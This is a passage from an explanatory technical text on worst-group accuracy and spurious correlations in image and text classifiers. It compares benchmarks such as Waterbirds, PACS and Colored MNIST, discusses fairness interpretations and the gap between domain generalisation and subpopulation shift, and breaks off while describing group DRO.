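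*DRoP* (2024) shows how the choice of average can change how well a method appears to work. DRoP shrinks a training set by removing many examples from the groups or classes on which a model does well and few from those on which it does poorly. On Waterbirds, this leaves a relatively large share of minority examples. When DRoP removed 60% of the images or more, the training-weighted average fell sharply, because about 95% of its weight lies on the majority groups, which DRoP had cut most. The same models still had a strong raw test average compared with models trained on data shrunk in other ways. Both averages are valid, but the training-weighted one shows a real loss for anyone whose images have the original mixture, while the raw one gives much more weight to the groups that DRoP cut less.

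### Low scores as a sign of a shortcut

Ye and colleagues describe group robustness as both the consistency and the fairness of a model's performance across groups. These are two different reasons to care about the worst group, one diagnostic and one ethical. Low accuracy on that group may indicate that the classifier relies on the spurious attribute. It is also wrong for a system to fail the group of people for whom it works worst. Only the diagnostic reason applies to Waterbirds, because misclassifying a photo of a waterbird in a forest treats no one unfairly.

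As a diagnosis, a low minimum is ambiguous, because the worst group may simply be hard. Compare the invented classifier from the table with a second one:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First classifier** | 99% | 78% | 60% | 95% |
| **Second classifier** | 99% | 97% | 60% | 62% |

Two bird classifiers can both have a worst-group accuracy of 60% for different reasons. If the first loses 35 points on waterbirds when the background changes from water to land, that is good evidence of a shortcut. If the second loses only 2 points, it has trouble with waterbirds in general, and a method that made it ignore the background would hardly help. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is useful to also compare accuracy between groups that have the same label but different attributes.

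Wrong labels can also lower worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also evaluated methods on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. With the corrected labels, group DRO and the paper's own method did better on the ordinary test data than on the data with changed species, as one would expect. This suggests that label errors had lowered the scores on the original dataset.

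The problem gets worse with more groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) introduces image datasets in which each group combines a class with a visual style, so the number of groups grows with the square of the number of classes, *K*. A single unusually difficult group can bring down the minimum. For example, if each group independently had a 5% chance of being that difficult, 19% of datasets with four groups would contain at least one, compared with 96% of datasets with 64 groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* proposes looking at the *M* worst groups instead of only one. With *K* = 8, choosing models by their three worst groups almost always led to better results than choosing by the single worst.

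It also helps to know whether the same group is always the worst. If the same minority group is repeatedly the worst, that suggests a systematic cause such as a shortcut. If the worst group changes between evaluations, the minimum may only reflect small differences between groups that are about equally hard. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) measured how often the same group was the worst, using coverage rather than accuracy. When all groups shared one decision threshold, a single group was the worst in 85–100% of evaluations of models trained with ERM, and on Waterbirds that group was waterbirds on land. With a separate threshold for each group, no group was the worst in more than 41% of evaluations.

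### Low scores as unfairness

The ethical argument is clearest for systems that serve people. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that works well on average but often misunderstands speakers with a minority accent. They treat accuracy as a resource to be distributed and apply the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group.

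A high average can also be unstable. In a simulation, two groups start with the same number of users and similarly high accuracy. Users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, and the system retrains with ERM on data from those who remain. Small random differences make one group slightly smaller, so ERM gives it less weight, its accuracy falls, and more of its users leave. After 500 rounds, that group has almost disappeared from the data.

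In fairness research, the corresponding goal is minimax group fairness, which means minimising the largest error rate of any group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, contrast it with the more common demand for equal error rates. If one group is harder to classify than another, the only way to equalise their error rates may be to make more mistakes on the easier group, which helps nobody. A minimax solution gives no group a higher error rate than it would have under any solution that equalises the rates.

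Yang and colleagues note that maximising worst-group performance is identical to minimax fairness when an attribute such as a demographic category defines the groups. In most of the benchmarks here, the groups also depend on the label, which changes the score. In the X-ray example, the rule that always predicts "no pneumonia" is right for 65.8% of the Mount Sinai images and 98.8% of the NIH images, so its worst-group accuracy is 65.8% if the groups are the two hospitals. If each hospital's images are also split by label, its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Splitting by label is stricter, and arguably better ethically, since the rule harms the patients with pneumonia.

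The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that Rawls's principle is extremely risk-averse, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the same criticism applies to their approach. Three objections apply to worst-group accuracy in particular.

First, worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect gains in other groups. If the first invented classifier improved from 78% to 95% on landbirds on water, its worst-group accuracy would still be 60%. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) makes the same point about money. If the worst-off person has €10 under two distributions, the principle ranks them as equal, whatever the others have. Worse, a classifier that scored 61% on waterbirds on land and 62% on the other three groups would beat the invented one by a point on worst-group accuracy, despite being 16 to 37 points less accurate on those three groups.

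*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) describes a less extreme principle, prioritarianism, which gives the worst-off more weight without ignoring the rest. The minimum is the limiting case in which their weight is infinite. Suppose we add up the four group accuracies but count the lowest one *k* times. The invented classifier then scores 60*k* + 272 and its rival 61*k* + 186, so the rival scores higher only if *k* is greater than 86, which is more weight than most people would put on one group.

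Second, worst-group accuracy ignores group size. In one comparison on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% worst-group accuracy for ERM, against 93.5% and 91.4% for group DRO. On 10,000 new images with the training mixture, ERM would make about 300 errors and group DRO about 650. About 117 of the images would show waterbirds on land, usually the worst group for ERM. Group DRO would make at least 32 fewer errors on these images and about 380 more on the others. This could be worthwhile if the mixture is likely to change or if errors on the rare group are especially serious, but not in general. Yang and colleagues warn that such methods could cause excess harm where overall accuracy matters most.

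Third, the score protects groups but not individuals. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes this kind of objective as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Only the average counts within a group, so a subgroup can do badly without affecting the score. Taking the minimum over individuals doesn't work for classifiers, because a classifier that makes a single mistake would score 0. Judging search engines by their worst result has a similar problem. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) found that it left 83% of the entries in a 2021 competition tied. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* suggests using the average outcome for the worst-off 5% of people as a compromise.

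Diana and colleagues offer a practical way to limit the first two problems. Several models can have the same lowest possible maximum error but different overall error, so they choose the one with the lowest overall error. They also let the user relax the requirement. Let $\epsilon(h)$ be the overall error of model *h* and $\epsilon_k(h)$ its error on group *k*. The user sets a limit γ and solves:

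$$\min_h \; \epsilon(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_k(h) \le \gamma \text{ for every group } k$$

Sometimes a slightly higher γ allows a much lower overall error. Readers who see only the worst-group score can't tell whether this trade-off was available.

### Why precision can fall as the worst group improves

For a group of ill patients, accuracy is the share that the classifier catches. A doctor reading a report wants to know what share of the flagged patients are ill. This is the precision, the number of true positives divided by all positive predictions. In their 2023 benchmark, SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have a higher unweighted mean accuracy across groups but a lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class.

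In a hypothetical example, two classifiers classify the same 1,000 patients from two hospitals, 100 of whom are ill. The second classifier is more likely to flag a patient.

| | Patients | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ill, hospital A** | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| **Ill, hospital B** | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| **Healthy, hospital A** | 200 | 16 | 40 |
| **Healthy, hospital B** | 700 | 7 | 105 |

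For the ill, flagging is the right answer, and for the healthy it is a mistake. The scores are:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| **Unweighted group mean** | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 94.9% | 84.3% |
| **Precision for "ill"** | 75.8% | 37.8% |

The first classifier does worst on the ill patients at hospital B, detecting 8 of 20. The second detects 16, and its worst-group accuracy is twice as high. But it also flags 145 healthy people, compared with 23 for the first, so most of its alarms are false. Because the healthy groups are large, even a moderate error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are ill patients.

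The unweighted group mean rises together with the minimum because it is built from the same four accuracies, and the worst group makes up a quarter of it. Both are unaffected by the size of the groups. Precision depends on how common the condition is. Let *r* be the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags, *s* the share of healthy patients whom it flags, and π the share of all patients who are ill:

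$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + s(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the patients were ill and *r* and *s* stayed the same, precision would fall only from 96.6% to 84.5%. The conflict is therefore most serious for rare conditions, where worst-group accuracy is also most likely to be low.

Yang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, which seems too strong. A perfect classifier scores 100% on both measures, and a model that learns better features of the disease can improve on both. The trade-off arises when models differ mainly in how readily they predict the rare class. Several of the methods in SubpopBench give rare classes more weight, so the correlation may well reflect that difference. Yang and colleagues count calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as a second trade-off because it is negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy. But lower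 calibration error is better, so if the correlation is as they describe, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tend to be better calibrated.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also finds that mean accuracy across groups and worst-group accuracy tend to rise together. It uses the mean as its main measure because the mean is smoother and easier to analyse mathematically, but it also reports worst-group accuracy and the gap between the best and worst groups. The gap is a poor target by itself because a classifier can close it by getting worse on its best group.

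A worst-group score is most informative when published with the accuracy and number of test examples for every group. Readers can then see which group is the worst, check for a shortcut by comparing groups with the same label, and compute an average with weights that suit their own data. With two classes, they can also calculate the precision. Authors who have space for only one more number should report an average and its weights or, if the classifier will be used to detect something rare, the precision at the frequency expected in use.

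## How do these benchmarks differ from domain generalisation benchmarks?

Domain generalisation benchmarks test a classifier on data from sources absent from training, like the X-rays from Indiana, whereas worst-group benchmarks test it on groups it saw in training, though some only rarely. Researchers often discuss both problems as "distribution shift" and try the same training methods on both, but with very different results.

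### The definitions in WILDS

Koh and colleagues define both problems using the earlier mixture formulas, with domains in place of groups. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{test}}$ be the sets of domains with positive weight in the training and test mixtures.

- In domain generalisation, the two sets have no member in common: $D_{\text{train}} \cap D_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$. The usual goal is a low average error on the test data.
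- In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, $D_{\text{test}} \subseteq D_{\text{train}}$, but the weights differ. The usual goal is a low error on the worst test domain.

Koh and colleagues also use "domain" for groups, including the 16 groups in CivilComments, although each of these depends on the label. CivilComments is the only one of their ten datasets with a pure subpopulation shift. Five are pure domain generalisation, and four combine the two.

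The table uses "domain" in the narrower sense of a source or condition of data collection.

| | Domain generalisation | Worst-group evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | A domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a drawing style | A group, such as waterbirds on land |
| **Does the unit depend on the label?** | Usually not | Usually |
| **Seen in training** | Other domains, but none of the test domains | Every group, some of them rarely |
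| **Source of difficulty** | Unfamiliar inputs | An attribute that suggests the wrong label |
| **Usual score** | Average accuracy on unseen domains | Accuracy on the worst group |

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) explains why the two kinds of benchmark differ in difficulty. A classifier trained on photographs may recognise animals by their surface texture. A line drawing lacks that texture, so the classifier loses some of its evidence and may become less accurate. The forest behind a waterbird, by contrast, is evidence for the wrong answer, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds can be confidently wrong.

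Domain generalisation isn't guaranteed to be possible, because a new domain could differ from the training domains in any way. Koh and colleagues therefore chose domains that resemble each other. In Camelyon17, for example, a classifier trained on tissue slides from some hospitals must detect tumours in slides from another. They also acknowledge that domain generalisation and subpopulation shift can't always be clearly separated, since a test domain may be present in training but very rare. Waterbirds on land, with 56 training images, are close to this case.

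### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a standard test for domain generalisation methods. The first version contains seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| **PACS** | Photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 |
| **VLCS** | Four older collections of photographs | 5 |
| **Office-Home** | Art, clip art, product images, real-world photos | 65 |
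| **Terra Incognita** | Four locations of wildlife cameras | 10 |
| **DomainNet** | Six styles, from clip art to quick drawings | 345 |
| **Rotated MNIST** | Handwritten digits at six angles | 10 |
| **Colored MNIST** | Handwritten digits with three colour patterns | 2 |

For each dataset and training method, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hide one domain and train on the others.
2. Train 20 networks with randomly drawn hyperparameters.
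3. Select one of the 20 by a fixed rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains hidden, and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole experiment three times, which required training 45,900 networks. Most of these domain generalisation datasets have only four domains, and *NICO++: Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) explains that researchers hold out one domain at a time for testing to keep the training data as varied as possible.

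The final score on a domain generalisation benchmark such as PACS combines the accuracies of several classifiers. ERM's 85.7% on PACS is the mean of 88.1% on paintings, 77.9% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches, each from networks not trained on that style. The lowest, 77.9%, is therefore not comparable to a worst-group accuracy, which is a single classifier's lowest accuracy across the groups in its test data.

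Step 3 is difficult because the tester is supposed to know nothing about the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside 20% of each training domain and selects the network with the highest accuracy on these images. It assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** hides a second domain, trains on the rest and tests on that second domain. It does this for each training domain in turn, selects the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that all domains, including the hidden one, are like random draws from one population of domains.
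- **Test-domain validation** selects the network by its accuracy on part of the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They limit it to 20 looks at the hidden domain, one for each choice of hyperparameters.

They argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing hyperparameters is part of learning.

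### Standard training did as well as the special methods

The first version of DomainBed compared ERM with eight methods designed for robustness to changes in the data. One was group DRO, here with domains as the groups. The average accuracies over all seven datasets were:

| Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training-domain validation** | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
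| **Leave-one-domain-out** | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| **Test-domain validation** | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both train a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in every domain. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Group DRO did slightly worse than ERM. About three quarters of its deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

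ERM also beat earlier published results, including the previous best of 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. They add that other methods might also improve with these techniques, so the result mainly supports using stronger baselines.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%. Two differences between the benchmarks probably explain most of this contrast. The backgrounds in Waterbirds give ERM a misleading shortcut that another method can correct for, while PACS uses styles chosen to look different, with no such shortcut built in. Group DRO also gives more weight to groups with high training loss. In Waterbirds, these include the rare groups that determine the test score. In PACS, they might be sketches, and giving sketches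 more weight need not improve accuracy on cartoons.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) supports the first explanation. In experiments with artificial correlations, domain generalisation methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied completely on the correlation and did worse than chance when it reversed in the test data. The domain generalisation methods still did far worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

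In more recent results on PACS, newer methods do somewhat better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM and up to 87.3% for other methods. The two best results come from mixture-of-experts networks, which send different inputs through different parts of the network, so the architecture may account for some of the gain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

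These scores are hard to judge because nobody knows what accuracy is achievable on an unseen style. For Waterbirds, the 85.6% that ERM reached on birds without backgrounds gives a rough standard. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after training only on realistic images, and point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons could label a few.

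It is also unclear whether the hidden domains are new to the network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test data may leak into the standard protocol. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within standard benchmarks are not well separated and that CLIP does well on them without further training, possibly because its pretraining data included similar or identical images.

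### Are the domains balanced?

Some descriptions call the domains in these benchmarks "balanced", in contrast to the groups in Waterbirds. The image counts in PACS show that this is not true of their size:

| | Paintings | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 379 | 389 | 189 | 772 |
| **Elephant** | 255 | 457 | 202 | 740 |
| **Giraffe** | 285 | 346 | 182 | 753 |
| **Guitar** | 184 | 135 | 186 | 608 |
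| **Horse** | 201 | 324 | 199 | 816 |
| **House** | 295 | 288 | 280 | 80 |
| **Person** | 449 | 405 | 432 | 160 |
| **Total** | 2,048 | 2,344 | 1,670 | 3,929 |

There are more than twice as many sketches as photos, and the mix of labels differs between them. People make up 26% of the photos but 4% of the sketches, and houses 17% of the photos but 2% of the sketches.

The DomainBed software balances the domains during training by taking a batch of the same size from each training domain at every step. If paintings are the hidden domain, the network therefore sees a given photo about 2.4 times as often as a given sketch. Even ERM weights the domains equally in this setup, whereas standard training on Waterbirds does not weight the groups equally. The final score also counts each hidden domain equally, whatever its size.

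"Balanced" is more accurate if it means that the domain carries little information about the label. In PACS, someone guessing the label without seeing the image would be right 17% of the time by always guessing "dog", and 22% of the time if they knew the style. In the Waterbirds training set, always guessing "landbird" is right 77% of the time, and knowing the background raises this to 95%.

Yang and colleagues measure the strength of such a relationship with normalised mutual information:

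$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *I* is how much knowing the attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*. The result is 0 if the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 if each determines the other. The counts above give 0.05 for style and label in PACS, compared with 0.67 for background and label in Waterbirds.

PACS may not be typical of every domain generalisation dataset. *Correct-N-Contrast* claims only that the classes within each domain are usually less skewed than the groups in spurious correlation datasets, and gives Office and VLCS as examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct for a given image. In PACS, for example, the correct label for a drawing of a horse is still "horse", even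 though horses are more common among the sketches than among the photos.

### Colored MNIST fits both definitions

Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. The label depends on whether the digit is low or high, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third, so the correlation is reversed in the third domain.

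ERM's accuracy depends on which domain is hidden. These figures use training-domain validation:

| Hidden domain | Colour match in hidden domain | Colour match in training | ERM on hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 90% | 45% | 72.7% |
| **Second** | 80% | 50% | 73.2% |
| **Third** | 10% | 85% | 10.0% |

In the last row, a rule based on colour is right for 85% of the training images and a rule based on the digit is right for 75%. When the two rules disagree, the colour rule is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate classifier for the training data ignores the digit. Such a classifier would score 10% on the hidden domain, as ERM did. In the other two rows, the two training domains have opposite correlations that roughly cancel out, so colour is almost useless and ERM comes close to the 75% that is possible with the digit.

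ERM's DomainBed score on Colored MNIST, 52.0%, is the average of these three results. Averaging makes ERM's performance look mediocre, although it fails almost completely on the only test where the correlation in training is misleading.

Training-domain validation also makes it hard for any method to do well on the third domain. A network that uses colour scores about 85% on the validation data and one that uses the digit scores about 75%, so the rule wrongly selects the network that uses colour. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, scored 10.1% under this rule. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected networks on the hidden domain instead, IRM reached 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. IRM could therefore learn a better classifier, but validation on the training domains could not identify which network had learned it.

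Experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) suggest that the kind of training domain matters more than the number of domains. Adding a fourth domain with a somewhat weaker correlation in the usual direction left a large gap between the reversed domain and the typical one. The gap was much smaller when the added domain had a reversed correlation instead.

The same test is also a subpopulation shift if each combination of label and colour is treated as a group. All four groups occur in all three domains, and the digits within a group have the same distribution in each domain. When the third domain is held out for testing, the two groups whose colour matches the label make up 85% of the training data but 10% of the test data. In every domain, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the colour rule and 75% for the digit rule. A tester who knows the groups can therefore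 detect the shortcut without a domain where the colour correlation is reversed.

### FMoW has new years and known regions

In FMoW-WILDS, the classifier identifies how land or buildings in satellite images are used. The domains are combinations of year and region. Koh and colleagues train on images from before a certain year and test on later ones, so the test years are new, but the same regions appear in training and testing. The score is the lowest accuracy in any region. In their example, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, the regions are not defined by the label, so the 32.8% is an average over schools, shopping centres and all the other categories in Africa.

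The 22.5-point difference is a good reason not to rely on the classifier in Africa, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the region as a shortcut. Africa may have fewer training images, or buildings with the same use may look different there. *Spawrious* notes that the mix of labels differs between Africa and the other regions, but the test images do not reverse this relationship. Comparing accuracy on the same land use in different regions would help separate these explanations.

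### Two ways to classify the shifts

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) places both types of benchmark on a common scale. It considers only features that do not determine the label. Features that appear in only one of the training and test sets, such as a new drawing style, produce diversity shift. Those that appear in both sets but have a different relationship with the label in each produce correlation shift.

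Let *p* and *q* be the training and test distributions, *S* the set of features that appear in only one of them, and *T* the set that appear in both:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set.

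For example, suppose a version of Colored MNIST has one training domain, where the colour matches the label 90% of the time, and a test domain, where it matches 10% of the time. Each colour makes up half of each domain. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8 between domains, so the changes sum to 1.6. Multiplying this sum by the square root term, √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, gives 0.8 per colour. Adding the two colours and halving the result gives a correlation shift of 0.8. The diversity shift is 0 because both colours appear in both domains.

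Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ye, Li and colleagues estimate them by training a network to tell training images from test images and using its internal features as *z*. For this version of Colored MNIST, they obtained 0.67 for correlation shift and 0.00 for diversity shift. When they added a new colour to the test images and left the correlation unchanged, the estimates were 0.00 and 0.93. So the method is somewhat imprecise, but it separates the two shifts well in a simple case.

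Most of the examined datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO (a collection of images of animals and vehicles in different contexts) have correlation shift. None of the 15 special training methods consistently beat ERM on both kinds of shift. Group DRO ranked slightly above ERM for correlation shift and slightly below it for diversity shift.

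Yang and colleagues divide the problem differently in SubpopBench, with four basic types of subpopulation shift. The examples in this table apply their definitions to the X-rays:

| Type | In training | In testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spurious correlation** | An attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall | The attribute is no more common with that label | Most pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai |
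| **Attribute imbalance** | One attribute value is much rarer than another among images with the same label | The values are equally common | One hospital supplies few images of either label |
| **Class imbalance** | One label is much rarer than another | The labels are equally common | Few images show pneumonia |
| **Attribute generalisation** | An attribute value is absent | The value is present | Images from Indiana |

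Attribute generalisation corresponds to domain generalisation and roughly to diversity shift, while spurious correlation corresponds to correlation shift. The other two types have no counterpart in *OoD-Bench*. If a hospital is rare in training and common in testing, but the proportion of its patients with pneumonia stays the same, both of the integrals above are 0. A classifier may still do badly on that hospital's images because it has seen so few of them. Class imbalance is missing because Ye, Li and colleagues assume that the overall frequency of each label does not change.

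Real datasets can belong to several types. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under the first three, but they list MultiNLI only under attribute imbalance, although researchers often use it as a spurious correlation benchmark. In MultiNLI, a negation word is strong evidence of contradiction, but few sentence pairs contain one, so the normalised mutual information is only about 0.04. A dataset can therefore have a low value overall even when the correlation is strong in a small part of it.

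### When average accuracy predicts accuracy after the shift

There would be little need for special robustness benchmarks if the classifier with higher ordinary test accuracy also did better after every shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a relationship close to this. For many models and datasets, accuracy on data like the training data ("in-distribution" accuracy) correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data. The examples included variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images from FMoW-WILDS and wildlife camera photos.

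Such a correlation makes sense if models differ mainly in general ability. A better model recognises more animals at both the old and the new camera locations. The pattern can change if models differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. On Colored MNIST, switching from the digit rule to the colour rule raises accuracy from 75% to 85% on the training mixture but lowers it from 75% to 10% on the reversed domain.

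The group formulas show when this reversal happens. Suppose that a change to a model raises its accuracy on the majority groups by *u* and lowers it on the minority groups by *v*. Let ρ be the share of majority examples in training and ρ′ their share in testing. The change improves accuracy on the training mixture but reduces it on the test mixture if:

$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \;<\; \frac{u}{v} \;<\; \frac{1-\rho'}{\rho'}$$

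For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ρ′ = 0.5, the condition holds when *u*/*v* is between about 0.05 and 1. A model can therefore score higher on the training mixture by gaining just over one point on the majority groups for every 19 it loses on the minority groups. If ρ′ is at least ρ, no value of *u*/*v* satisfies the condition, so the test cannot penalise the shortcut in this way.

A relationship between subpopulations can also be curved. Three results on Waterbirds by Sagawa and colleagues illustrate this:

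| Training | Training-weighted average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM, one pass through the data** | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| **ERM, until it fits the training data** | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| **Group DRO** | 93.5% | 91.4% |

With more training, ERM improves on both measures. Group DRO then improves the worst group further but lowers the average. A model with an average of about 93.5% can therefore fail almost completely on the worst group or perform very well on it, and a straight line would describe these points poorly.

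In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten algorithms that use unlabelled test images, rather than in-distribution accuracy, to predict a model's accuracy after a shift. Some algorithms, for example, use the model's confidence or how often different models agree. With 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, they measured how well each algorithm ranked the models, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a reversed ranking. For the three subpopulation shift datasets, the test set was the worst group.

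| Dataset | Mean rank correlation | Algorithms above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **NICO++** | 0.71 | 9 of 10 |
| **Office-Home** | 0.63 | 5 of 10 |
| **PACS** | 0.55 | 5 of 10 |
| **Terra Incognita** | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| **Waterbirds** | 0.06 | 1 of 10 |
| **CelebA** | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| **CheXpert** (chest X-rays) | −0.25 | 1 of 10 |

One algorithm had a rank correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, so it ranked the models almost exactly in reverse. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. Models trained with ERM on CelebA, for example, confidently classify blond men as not blond, and an algorithm that relies on confidence treats such mistakes as correct answers.

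Yu, Li and colleagues tested five of the algorithms on single classes of PACS to check whether the algorithms simply do badly on small parts of a dataset. The mean correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their view that spurious correlations are important. But spurious correlations can't be the only cause of failure, because Terra Incognita was nearly as difficult as Waterbirds. The subpopulation results come from only 30 models per dataset, and the CelebA test set has just 180 photos, so small differences between models are unreliable.

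Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular domain generalisation benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether removing spurious correlations helps, because their shifts do not change those correlations in a way that hurts the model. This would explain why ERM is often the best method on these benchmarks, even though many researchers expect models that rely on spurious correlations to fail after a shift. The paper also derives conditions for a suitable test. A benchmark that meets them should not show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after the shift, but most leading benchmarks do.

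*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states one such condition, which is that the correlation between the label and the non-causal features must reverse or become sufficiently weak after the shift. Colored MNIST meets this condition when the third domain is hidden. In a description of the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

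A more optimistic interpretation of the line is that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If so, the benchmarks are representative and methods to remove the correlations are seldom needed. One can also defend the benchmarks by their purpose. Koh and colleagues chose their datasets to reflect real applications, and a hospital that wants to know how well a tumour detector will work on its slides needs a realistic test, whether or not a shortcut is the main difficulty. It is fair to call such a dataset "misspecified" only when researchers use it as evidence about spurious correlations.

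The line also depends on which models the researcher compares. If all of them rely equally on the background and differ only in how well they recognise birds, their average and worst-group accuracies could rise together even on Waterbirds. A positive correlation can therefore occur despite a serious shortcut. To test the argument properly, the researcher should include some models that rely on the suspected shortcut much less than others.

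In a later paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the shifted test data. This weakens the optimistic interpretation, since a positive trend across the whole test set can hide the opposite trend in a large part of it. It also suggests that some of the criticised benchmarks do contain useful tests of spurious correlations. The method looks for examples that produce the reversal, so finding some is not very surprising by itself. It is more persuasive that the examples in a subset have recognisable content in common, as one would expect if a shared feature were misleading the models.

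## Which training methods raise worst-group accuracy, and what must they know about the groups?

Most methods that raise worst-group accuracy give extra weight to examples that ERM tends to get wrong. They differ mainly in how they find these examples. If every training example has a group label, a method can look up the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. Without labels, it has to infer which examples belong to those groups. Group labels are expensive because someone has to add them by hand, which in CivilComments means marking every identity that each comment mentions. Someone must also have noticed the spurious attribute before it can be labeled.

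A method with more information has an advantage, so it is only fair to compare scores within the same tier of access to group labels:

| Tier | Use of group labels in training data | Use of group labels in validation data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training labels** | Train the model | Choose hyperparameters | Group DRO |
| **Validation labels for fitting** | None | Fit part of the model and choose hyperparameters | Deep feature reweighting |
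| **Validation labels for selection** | None | Choose hyperparameters | Just Train Twice |
| **No labels** | None | None | Balancing the classes |

The test data has group labels in every tier, because nobody could compute worst-group accuracy without them.

### Group DRO

Group DRO, in the version by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the training loss of the worst group. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss on group *g*. The objective can take two equivalent forms:

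$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The *q*'s are group weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal for the same reason that no test mixture is worse than the worst group alone. The second form is more convenient for training, since the weights can change gradually. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a group *g* at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
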